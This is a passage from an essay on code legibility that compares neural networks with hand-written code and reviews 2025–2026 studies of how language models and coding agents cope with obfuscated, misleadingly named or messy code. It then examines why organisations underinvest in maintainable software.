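Translate's neural network had fewer faults than the old system, but each one was harder to explain. Schuster's list of remaining problems includes "5 days ago" becoming "6 days ago" in Korean, although the network was on average significantly better with numbers than the old system. He adds that many improvements are boring work, such as cleaning data and building new test sets.

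Some faults are also hard to notice. Ré, who considers networks easier to maintain, gives the example of a model that seemed to recognize people's gender from their irises but was detecting mascara. Tests would not reveal this if the women in the test images wore mascara too.

### Making the training data legible

Ré's research suggests a way to recover some legibility. To train a network to read chest X-rays, his group wrote 20 short rules that label doctors' written reports, then applied those labels to the matching images. Writing the rules took eight hours. Ré, whose group developed the method, says the results matched those from labels that had taken person-years to produce by hand.

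One rule marks a report as abnormal if it contains a word beginning with "pneumo", such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), so it would also mark a report that says there is no pneumothorax. The group's software reduces these errors by combining the rules and estimating how reliable each one is. Anyone who reads the rule can see the mistake, correct it and retrain the network, which is much easier than finding the same mistake in thousands of labels. This doesn't help if the labels are right and the network has learned to rely on something like the mascara.

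### When a network is the cheaper choice

Nobody knows how to write a legible program that recognizes faces as well as a network does, so the owner has to choose between a network and a worse product. Karpathy describes this as a choice between a 90 per cent accurate model that people understand and a 99 per cent accurate one that they don't. Over a million cases a year, the legible model would make 90,000 more errors. If each error costs 10 cents, the loss is $9,000 a year, or nine days of a programmer's time at $1,000 a day, and easier maintenance could well make up for it. If each error costs $10, the loss is equivalent to 900 days a year, which easier maintenance would recover only in a very large system.

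Karpathy's percentages are only an illustration, and the real gap may be smaller. In Ré's X-ray project, an older kind of model scored 0.88 for accuracy and the best network scored 0.91. The older model also learned from data, so the comparison doesn't show how well hand-written rules would have done, but it suggests that the gap is worth measuring before choosing a network.

Karpathy limits his claim to tasks where the program is hard to design and people can test the results easily and repeatedly. Billing is better suited to hand-written code. O'Reilly points out that a few simple business rules are easy to program, while it is hard to imagine collecting the data to train a model on them. A customer who disputes a bill will also want to know how the company calculated it. If the tax rate changes, a programmer can change one number instead of waiting for examples of bills at the new rate.

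Many systems include some tasks that need a trained network and others that hand-written code can handle. In a self-driving car, a network can recognize the stop sign while an ordinary rule makes the car stop, so the developer uses a network only where there is no good alternative.

Warden predicted in 2017 that within ten years most software jobs wouldn't involve programming. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, observes that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on conventional code, but that AI assistants are now involved in nearly every change to it. If Warden's forecast comes true, it will probably be because language models write and maintain conventional code, not because networks have replaced it.

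## Language models and coding agents on clean and messy code

Some code now has more AI readers than human ones. If coding agents work on messy code as easily as on clean code, the saving on each change (s in the break-even condition) shrinks as agents make more of the changes. But language models learned to program largely from code that people wrote for each other, so clear names and familiar structure may help them too.

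### Three ways to obscure a function

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Companies obfuscate code to stop others from copying it, and researchers do it to test how much a reader depends on names and layout. Here is an invented function that adds up a customer's payments and skips refunds, which are negative, followed by three obfuscated versions:

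```
# Original
def total_paid(payments):
    total = 0
    for amount in payments:
        if amount > 0:
            total = total + amount
    return total

# Meaningless names
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        if c > 0:
            b = b + c
    return b

# Misleading names
def largest_payment(payments):
    largest = 0
    for amount in payments:
        if amount > 0:
            largest = largest + amount
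    return largest

# Flattened control flow
def total_paid(payments):
    step = 0
    while True:
        if step == 2:
            return total
        if step == 1:
            for amount in payments:
                if amount > 0:
                    total = total + amount
            step = 2
        if step == 0:
            total = 0
            step = 1
```

For the amounts 3, −2 and 5, all four versions return 8. A reader who trusts the name "largest_payment" will answer 5. Control-flow flattening cuts a function into numbered steps and puts them in a loop that checks which step comes next, so the steps no longer have to be written in the order they run. In this example, they run from bottom to top.

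Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested seven small models on these kinds of obfuscation and compared them with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. The task was to predict what a function of fewer than 15 lines would return for a given input. These are the results for three of the models and for the students:

| Correct answers | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, with meaningless names |
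|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |

The DeepSeek model has 7 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy fell 12 percentage points when the names were misleading, while the students' fell about 2.5, so it seems to have relied on names more than they did. It was still right more often than the students. The absolute scores are hard to compare, though, because the researchers ran each model with 21 prompts, some of which were designed to hinder it, for instance by limiting the answer to 50 tokens.

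Meaningless names did much less harm than misleading ones, and Llama did better with them than with the original names. Le and colleagues suggest that removing familiar names discourages superficial pattern matching, but with only 20 functions in the test, a few odd cases could also produce such a rise. The same caution applies to the students classed as experts, who were also undergraduates and probably few in number. Their score rose from 40 to 56 per cent when the names were misleading.

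### What names do for larger models

Names matter most when a model has to work out what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a class that implements the game Minesweeper. The model identified the game and described how a player wins when the class had its original names, but when the names were meaningless, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Without meaningful names, a loop that adds 1 to the neighbours of a cell could belong to many kinds of program.

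Across a set of such classes, removing the names lowered the average score of GPT-4o's summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and of DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. For solutions to programming competitions, where variables often have names like "a" and "n" anyway, GPT-4o's score fell by only about three points.

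The researchers also asked the models for the output of programs, which doesn't depend on the names. Accuracy still fell, from 85.7 to 76.1 per cent for the classes and from 85.4 to 71.2 per cent for the competition programs. The researchers suspect that names help a model recall similar programs from its training data. If so, part of this loss would not occur with a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

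*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) reports that obfuscation lowered four smaller models' scores on a similar task by about 6 to 12 percentage points. One of its examples shows that a good name can also shorten a model's work without changing its answer. A function called "binomialCoefficient" calculated the number of ways to choose two things out of three. The model recognized the name, recalled the formula and answered 3. After the researchers renamed the function and added code that does nothing, the model worked through every branch and arithmetic step before reaching the same answer. Companies pay for those extra steps because providers bill for the tokens a model writes.

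Stronger models seem to depend less on names. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate short functions from four programming languages into Python and tested the translations. GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9 per cent of the original functions and 90.0 per cent of the obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better on the obfuscated functions than on the originals, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8 to 59.6 per cent.

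These functions are standard exercises that may well have been in the models' training data, and none of the obfuscation methods was designed to give functions misleading names. So the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could manage without good names in a large private system. But it does give a reason to be careful about using AI to tidy code before working on it. When the researchers had each model restore the obfuscated code to a readable form before translating it, the success rate fell for six of the seven models, because the restoration broke functions that the model could translate without it.

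### Wrong names that survive a clean-up

A capable model may keep a wrong name even when it has worked out what the code does. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave false names to parts of two JavaScript programs, obfuscated the programs, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make them readable again. One program simulated objects that push each other apart, with "repulsion" renamed "attraction".

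With the ordinary request, Claude's version contained the false names in all 13 runs. In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, Claude wrote a false name in the code but correctly described the operation in a comment or explanation, so the next person to work on the code would find a variable called "attraction" next to a remark about repulsion.

Telling Claude to verify the names made no difference in any of nine runs, even with a warning that some might be deliberately misleading. When asked to write a fresh implementation, Claude kept false names in only one of five runs for the first program and none of five for the second. It also corrected false names when the code was otherwise readable, so they may be most likely to survive in code that is hard to follow in other ways.

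One person carried out this case study on two programs, and judged the comments knowing which names were false. Somebody who wants to recover the original source might prefer a model that keeps the names it finds. But the result is a warning for anyone planning to modernize an old system by automatic translation, because a name that has been wrong since 1985 could easily stay wrong in the new version.

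### The same tasks on cleaner and messier code

Predicting the output of 15 lines is very different from maintaining a system. Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of code repositories for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). The two versions in each pair did the same thing, but one had far fewer violations of SonarQube's rules. In three pairs, AI agents had made a clean repository messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into large ones. In the other three, agents had cleaned up a messy one. After each round of changes, the agents reran the repository's tests to check that its behaviour had not changed.

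The researchers then wrote 33 programming tasks and had Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, do each one ten times on each version, for 660 runs in all. The instructions described the desired result without naming any files, so the agent had to find the relevant ones itself. Hidden tests checked the work.

The agent passed about the same share of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions (91.3 per cent) as on the messier ones (92.1 per cent). On the cleaner versions, it read 7.1 per cent fewer tokens and wrote 8.5 per cent fewer. It also went back to files it had already edited 34 per cent less often, which the researchers interpret as less uncertainty about its changes.

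The saving came from tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 10.7 per cent fewer tokens. On tasks in a single complicated part of the code, it read 1.8 per cent more. Two examples suggest why. In one repository, the clean-up had split two functions of several hundred lines into about ten named functions each. The agent could search for the right name, and it read 35 per cent fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up had left the central logic unchanged and spread the surrounding work over more functions, and the agent read 8 per cent more tokens.

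The exact size of the saving is uncertain. The cleaner version was cheaper in only 16 of the 27 tasks that the researchers expected cleanliness to affect. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40 per cent of the time. On six other tasks, designed so that cleanliness would not matter, the agent read 3.8 per cent more in the cleaner version, so differences of a few per cent can arise by chance. The most expensive of ten identical runs typically cost about two and a half times as much as the cheapest.

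Trivedi and Schmitt work for Sonar, whose product, SonarQube, defined which version of the code was cleaner. They also chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote the tasks. Yet they report that clean code did not help the agent succeed, a result that runs against Sonar's commercial interest.

The researchers also checked whether comments affected the comparison, because an agent uses tokens on every comment it reads. In one pair, the cleaner version had about 8,200 more lines of comments, and the agent read 1.2 per cent more tokens on it. After the researchers removed redundant comments and made the two versions similar, it read 18 per cent fewer. Part of that change reflects shorter files, and the researchers don't claim that the true saving is larger than 7 per cent. A long explanatory comment may therefore help a newcomer but slightly increase the number of tokens every agent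 uses.

The saving in money is small. If an agent's task costs $2 in tokens, a 7 per cent saving is 14 cents. A programmer's day of cleaning, at $1,000, would then take about 7,000 tasks to recover, and cleaning done by an agent for $50 would take about 360. These sums leave out the time that cleaner code saves programmers, so a company whose programmers still read the code would recover the cost sooner.

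### Review costs and broken refactorings

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran four review agents and one repair agent, with each of three models, on 465 changes that other agents had proposed to 246 repositories. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens. At that rate, a typical healthy change, at 9.7 points, would use 22 to 35 per cent fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, at 2.8. The agents took more turns to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments about it.

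The association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size. They interpret size as a mediator, but as in the earlier studies of human programmers, some files may be both long and unhealthy because they do difficult jobs. In either case, raising the score without shortening what the agent reads would probably save few tokens. Splitting a long file may not help, since spreading complicated code over more functions saved no tokens in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment.

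The researchers registered their plan in advance to guard against choosing the analysis that gives the best result, but the review agents had already started running, and the association was concentrated in the review stage. Borg's job at CodeScene again gives him an interest in the result.

Borg and his colleague Tornhill also took part in a study of whether AI breaks healthy code less often. For *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues took 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions and asked language models to refactor them. A refactoring counted as broken if the program then failed any of its tests. Healthy programs had a CodeHealth of at least 9:

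| Model | Healthy code broken | Unhealthy code broken | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% (not significant) |
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |

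The five medium-sized models clearly broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. The result for the two Anthropic systems is uncertain, partly because the researchers tested them on only 1,000 of the programs to save money. Claude Code broke healthy code 27 per cent less often, but it broke so few programs overall that the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with healthy code lowering its risk of breaking a program by more than half or raising it by almost a third.

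Claude Code's rate is low partly because it did less. It often only renamed variables and tidied the layout, which left the CodeHealth score unchanged in more than 60 per cent of its successful refactorings. A cautious agent can therefore work on unhealthy code quite safely if the code's owners accept modest improvements.

CodeHealth was also a poor guide to which refactorings would fail. The researchers used it with two other measures to predict which would succeed, and the predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Competition programs are also an unusual test, because people write them in a hurry and never expect to maintain them.

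### Instructions that are out of date

Many repositories now contain a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that covers how to test the program and where to find things. Like other documentation, it can become outdated as the code changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. The researchers planted bugs, then had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to fix them with the outdated line, a corrected line, or no line at all, in 732 runs.

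The agents fixed almost every bug in all three conditions. Sonnet averaged 7.8 actions (such as running a command or opening a file) with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers could not detect an increase in the other cases. With the line deleted, Sonnet again averaged 7.8 actions because it had to work out how to run the tests.

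In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of its own repair ran no tests. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, but because of how Sonnet had typed it, the computer still reported success. Sonnet went on to run real tests in all 19 runs, but an agent that stopped at the first apparent success could deliver a broken repair.

None of the 732 runs corrected the file, and none of the final reports suggested doing so. The agents had only been asked to fix a bug, but until someone corrects the outdated line, it will keep causing extra work. If agents fix 1,000 bugs a year and the average of two extra actions per bug holds, that one line adds 2,000 actions a year, while correcting it takes a minute. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey that flagged possibly outdated references in 23 per cent of 356 repositories.

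### Agents that extend their own code

All these experiments start with code that somebody else prepared, but an agent that maintains a system for years will mostly be reading what earlier agents wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages. In one, the agent writes a tool for searching Python code, then extends it to other programming languages and more complicated searches. At every stage, the agent receives a new description and its own earlier code, but not its earlier reasoning or the tests.

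The researchers measured erosion, which they define as the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function's score is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which scores 20 × 10 = 200, and five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which score 4 × 5 = 20 each. Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67 per cent.

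Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' attempts. In one, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding near-identical branches to the main function, so it grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Average erosion was 68 per cent in the agents' programs and 34 per cent in 473 open-source Python projects, and it rose over time in 53 per cent of those projects. The comparison is rough because the agents started from nothing and each stage changed a larger share of the program. Still, GitHub projects that adopted Cursor also became more complex, so the problem is not confined to this benchmark.

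The average cost of a stage grew 2.2 times from the first to the last. The agents' own messy code may explain some of that growth, but later stages also come with more code to read and more features to preserve, so even a well-structured program would cost more to extend at stage eight than at stage one. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give an agent a clean version of the same program halfway through and compare the costs from then on.

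Asking for better code helped at first. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan. In their abstract, they say such guidance lowered initial erosion and verbosity (the share of redundant lines) by up to a third. In their detailed results, the prompt listing bad habits lowered erosion by more than that, 34 to 58 per cent depending on the model, and verbosity by 28 to 36 per cent. Elsewhere they give the largest fall in erosion as 62.3 per cent.

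The prompts did not generally slow the later decay, although GPT 5.4's code improved over time with the first prompt. They raised the cost of each stage by 12.1 per cent on average. They also lowered the share of stages that passed every test. The drop was 2.3 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, but 2.4 and 3.6 points for the two prompts according to its results.

With the first prompt, the erosion of GPT 5.5's programs fell from 49 to 21 per cent, but the share of stages it fully solved also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. This fits poorly with the view that clean code is worth the effort when agents do the work. If clean structure made an agent's later work much easier, its success should have improved as the stages went on. Perhaps the benefit takes more than eight stages to appear, or the extra instructions distracted the model from the task.

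Newer models do not reliably write better-structured code either. GPT 5.5 had the lowest average erosion of the 15 models tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the older Opus 4.5. The test did not include Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 or other later models.

### Is rewriting now cheap?

If agents can replace a program with little effort, it matters less that its code decays. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In July 2026 he reported that he had ported 535,496 lines of it in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for another language or environment. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in 2025, so Sumner has an interest in making agents look capable.

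The port covered about 49,000 lines a day. One person reading for eight hours a day would have had 0.6 seconds per line, and a team of ten would have had six seconds. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so confidence in the result has to come mostly from tests. Tests that check a program from the outside are especially useful here because they can run on both the old version and the new one.

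A port is also easier than most rewrites, because the old program already defines what should happen in every unusual case, including those nobody wrote down. In SlopCodeBench, the agents had only descriptions with examples, and hidden tests covered cases they had to infer. The best model fully solved 14.8 per cent of the stages, and no model completed any problem without errors. These results support Osmani's doubt that teams will have specifications good enough to regenerate their code.

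The readability of the old source seems to matter little for translating short functions. GPT-4.1 translated obfuscated functions almost as well as the originals, since obfuscation keeps all the behaviour that a translation has to preserve. Readable code may matter more in a large program, where an agent has to find the relevant parts. Named functions cut an agent's reading by 35 per cent when it had to do this. Readable code also gives the agent a better chance of noticing a wrong name before copying it.

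So the claim that rewriting takes little effort looks plausible for programs with thorough tests, but much weaker for the old systems that people most want to replace. If no test covers a rule like the 1974 payroll exemption, an agent could drop it and every test would still pass. To write the missing tests, somebody has to find out what the program is supposed to do, which is much of the work that legible code would have saved.

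Eleven days is also too short to show how hard the new version will be to maintain. People who knew the old program can still find their way around a port that follows its structure closely, but if the agents reorganize the code as they go, the owner gets half a million lines that pass the tests and that nobody on the team has read.

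## Why organizations underinvest in legibility

If legible code saved companies money, they would probably have paid for it already, and any company that refused would probably have fallen behind its competitors. This is a serious objection to Fowler's view that high internal quality saves money overall, because software companies employ plenty of people who can calculate the savings.

A practice can be profitable and still be rare. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) gives the example of total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects. Studies found that companies seriously committed to it outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10 per cent of the Fortune 1000 had a well-developed programme. The committed companies may have been better managed to begin with, but the example gives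 reason to doubt that companies already do everything worth doing.

### Present bias

Tornhill and Borg blame hyperbolic discounting for companies' habit of trading code quality for speed, citing a 1997 paper by the economist David Laibson. People who discount hyperbolically give extra weight to the present, so they make choices they later regret.

Suppose that a cleanup takes five days in one quarter and saves eight days in the next. A manager counts the current quarter in full but halves everything later:

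| When the manager decides | Cost as it feels | Saving as it feels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter in advance | 2.5 days | 4 days | schedule the cleanup |
| When the quarter arrives | 5 days | 4 days | postpone it |

If the manager reschedules the cleanup for the following quarter, the same reversal happens. Ordinary impatience doesn't cause it. Someone who halves the value of everything for each quarter of delay would refuse both in advance, when they weigh 2.5 days of effort against a benefit of 2, and when the time comes, when they weigh 5 against 4.

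Tornhill and Borg name present bias but do not test for it. *Software practitioners’ point of view on technical debt payment* (2023) analyzes 653 survey responses from six countries. In most cases, respondents had not fixed the technical debt they described, mainly for reasons related to planning and management. Present bias would produce this result, but so would a sensible decision that other work was worth more.

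### The capability trap

Even a patient manager can underinvest if the benefits are hard to see. Repenning and Sterman describe one way this happens, the capability trap, which they observed in over a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications. A team's output is the time it spends working multiplied by its capability, or how much it produces per hour. Capability grows slowly when people spend time on improvement and decays when they don't. A team that falls behind its targets works longer hours, then takes time away from improvement. Output rises immediately because the team is spending more time working and its capability hasn't fallen yet. When capability does fall, the team misses its targets again and cuts improvement further.

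Suppose that a programmer spends 32 hours a week on features and 8 on upkeep, such as refactoring and documentation, which keeps productivity constant. Without the upkeep, the programmer has 40 hours for features but becomes 2 per cent less productive each month. This is the weekly output, measured in hours of work at the original speed:

| Months since the upkeep stopped | With upkeep | Without upkeep |
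|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 32 | 35.4 |
| 12 | 32 | 31.4 |
| 24 | 32 | 24.6 |

Dropping the upkeep raises weekly output for 11 months, and total output stays ahead for about two years, so a manager who leaves after 18 months has a good record. Resuming the upkeep after two years would at first cut weekly output further, from 24.6 to 19.7. If total output fell behind within weeks, as Fowler believes, managers would probably notice, so underinvestment is most likely where legibility takes a long time to pay back.

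Managers can also misjudge the effect of pressure. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands six more productive hours a week from each worker. Each worker gains two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six-hour gain and concludes that people had been slacking, overestimating the effect of the pressure on their effort by a factor of three.

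Their best evidence comes from a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, where a team stopped the refinery burning off butane. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. At Du Pont, chemical plants that adopted a maintenance programme based on the theory cut direct maintenance costs by 20 per cent on average, while costs rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that didn't.

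The Du Pont plants weren't randomly assigned, and Repenning and Sterman chose both cases because they were successes. Pump failures are also easier to count than programmers' confusion. Repenning and Sterman mention a software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time and loses time only later, when she returns to fix bugs, but they don't measure how much.

### When somebody else pays

An engineer who takes a shortcut has to deal with the consequences herself, unless she moves to another job first and leaves them to her successor. Suppose a programmer saves two days by leaving a module unexplained, and later programmers lose ten days as a result. The company loses eight days overall, but the programmer gets credit for finishing early.

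Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues (2015), in *Measure It?*, surveyed software staff at two multinational companies and a government research laboratory. They concluded that most of the decisions behind technical debt had been made long ago by other people. They also thought that many may have looked right at the time, so the survey is good evidence of the delay between a decision and its consequences, but not of selfishness.

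A company could reward people for sparing their successors trouble. Besker, Martini and Bosch (2022), in *The use of incentives to promote technical debt management*, asked about encouragement, rewards, compulsory rules and penalties, and found that only encouragement was used to any extent. Managers and their teams also had different impressions of when and how it was used. Most of the organizations that Repenning and Sterman studied rewarded people more for solving last-minute crises than for preventing them.

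AI may widen the gap between those who write code and those who maintain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5 per cent of the pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that people made with AI in open-source projects came from contributors who did not own the code. Most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review.

The losses can also fall on other organizations, which economists call an externality. Before Heartbleed, for instance, the OpenSSL library received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Suppose $200,000 of work on such a library would save 100,000 companies $100 each. The work would be worth fifty times its cost, but no company would spend $200,000 to save $100, and each would benefit just as much if another paid.

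Funding for OpenSSL rose sharply after Heartbleed, although companies had relied on it just as much before, so some of them had probably overlooked the risk rather than decided to let others pay. But when losses fall on outsiders, the owner's q, the expected loss that legibility prevents, leaves those losses out, so the owner's refusal to pay for legibility isn't evidence that it costs more than it saves overall.

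### What managers can see

In a survey by Ernst and colleagues, 75 per cent of the 574 people who answered one question agreed that dealing with technical debt had consumed a painful amount of their project's resources. Only 10 per cent of those who answered another question said their business managers were actively managing technical debt.

Tornhill and Borg present the 10 per cent as the result of a study with 1,831 participants, but 1,831 is the number who began the survey. Only 536 answered every question, and similar questions got about 480 to 490 answers, so the 10 per cent probably represents about 50 people. Developers were the largest group of respondents, and they may not be aware of everything their business managers do.

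*Technical Debt tracking* (Martini, Besker and Bosch, 2018) examined why refactoring goes unfunded. It surveyed 226 people in 15 large organizations, of whom about 7 per cent tracked debt methodically, and interviewed 13 people in three of the organizations. The interviewees said that managers could not always see the risks and benefits of refactoring, which made it hard to get a budget for large cleanups. If a cleanup involved several teams, several managers had to agree on its priority. One organization set aside 150 hours to begin a list of debts, which left no time to investigate them in depth. Teams therefore need money to collect the evidence that managers want before they fund a cleanup.

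Weak measurement probably favours new features over legibility, since sales from features appear in the accounts and avoided delays don't. But it doesn't prove that companies spend too little on legibility, because a manager who can't measure a benefit may also overestimate it. The people in this survey thought managing technical debt already took about a quarter of development time, so part of the problem may be that companies clean up the wrong code.

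### When low investment is sensible

Many products fail, and legibility is wasted on them. Suppose a start-up's product has a 30 per cent chance of surviving its first year. Writing legible code from the start takes an extra 20 days, while cleaning it up a year later takes 40. The start-up needs the cleanup only if the product survives, so the expected cleanup time is 12 days. Waiting saves time on average unless the messy code delays the team by more than eight days in the first year.

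Researchers mostly survey people who work on products that survived. These people have to deal with the old shortcuts and see them as mistakes, but nobody asks about the seven products in ten where the same shortcuts saved 20 days and did no harm. So programmers would complain about technical debt even if every company made the best possible decisions.

Releasing early can also be worth more than easy maintenance. If a month's delay costs a company $500,000 in lost sales, legible code would have to save 500 days of a programmer's time, at $1,000 a day, to make up for it. Besker and colleagues want companies to reduce their debt, but they accept that deliberate debt can shorten development, bring customer feedback sooner and increase revenue. In Ernst and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of respondents agreed that debt is used strategically. However, in most of the examples respondents gave,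 teams dealt with the debt only once repaying it could cost more than the shortcut had gained.

The prospect of faster cleanup is another reason to wait. If AI will cut the time a cleanup takes from 20 days to 10 within a year, the owner should do it now only if it would save more than 10 days of work in that year. This argument is strongest for code that rarely changes. It is weaker if the people who understand the code may leave, because recovering what they knew could take longer even as editing gets faster.

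Routine use of AI may not clean up code either. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had an agent make all the repairs suggested by automated reviewers, the median CodeHealth score did not change. The agent might have done better if the researchers had asked it to improve the code's structure rather than to address the reviewers' comments.

These arguments are weaker for long-lived systems, and 29 per cent of the systems in Ernst and colleagues' survey were more than ten years old. But such a system may have seemed unlikely to last two years when its programmers took the shortcuts.

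### Telling bias from sound judgement

A company's spending on legibility does not by itself reveal whether its managers are biased. Their other decisions give better clues:

| Evidence | If managers judge well | If they are biased or have poor incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Where teams clean up | mostly in code that will last and change often | little connection with either |
| Planned cleanups | teams postpone them when circumstances change | teams keep postponing them for no new reason |
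| Forecasts of what shortcuts will cost | right on average | usually too low |
| Managers who expect to leave soon | take the same shortcuts as others | take more shortcuts |

Forecasts would be easy to collect. Whoever takes a shortcut could write down how many days of extra work it will cause over the next year, and the team could later compare that forecast with the actual number. The comparison would need to include products that failed, or shortcuts would look worse than they were.

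An experiment would be more convincing. A company could choose half its teams at random and, for three years, reserve a tenth of their time for legibility. If those teams still produced more in total than the others, the company had been underinvesting. A six-month experiment could lead to the opposite conclusion, because it would count the lost working time but little of the gain in capability. The company would also need a good measure of output.

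### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that chose a simple measure, the number of merged pull requests per engineer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double that number within twelve months. Merging a pull request adds a proposed change to the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

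By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI was probably responsible for only part of this. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level, although they argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

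Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but the 12 per cent increase in older ones was not statistically significant. This may be because older code is harder to understand, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People did more reviewing in total, but the company coped mostly by moving review to automated tools, which covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Counting only the pull requests that a person reviewed, the number per reviewer rose roughly 1.6-fold.

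Programmers learn about code they didn't write partly by reviewing it, so this could be the start of a capability trap, in which measured output rises while people invest less in understanding each change. Not every organization has seen the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

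He and colleagues checked whether quality had suffered by looking at the merge rate and at reverts, which undo earlier changes. They call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. This is reasonable evidence that the company was not suddenly merging many obviously broken changes.

The revert rate is very weak evidence of whether people still understood the code. A team reverts a change when it notices that the change does harm. If a change works but nobody knows why, the team has no reason to revert it, and the lost understanding matters only when somebody has to modify that code or diagnose a fault in it. Naur's dead programs could run for years in this condition. A team that understands its code poorly might even revert less, because it misses subtle mistakes. He et al. acknowledge that their measures don't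 capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

A more direct test would be to pick changes merged six months ago and ask the developers responsible to explain, without using AI, why the code works as it does and what would happen if they altered it. Repeating this every year would show whether their answers were getting worse. Fifty half-hour interviews would take 25 hours of developers' time, a small expense for a company whose spending on one AI tool had reached $856 a month per developer.
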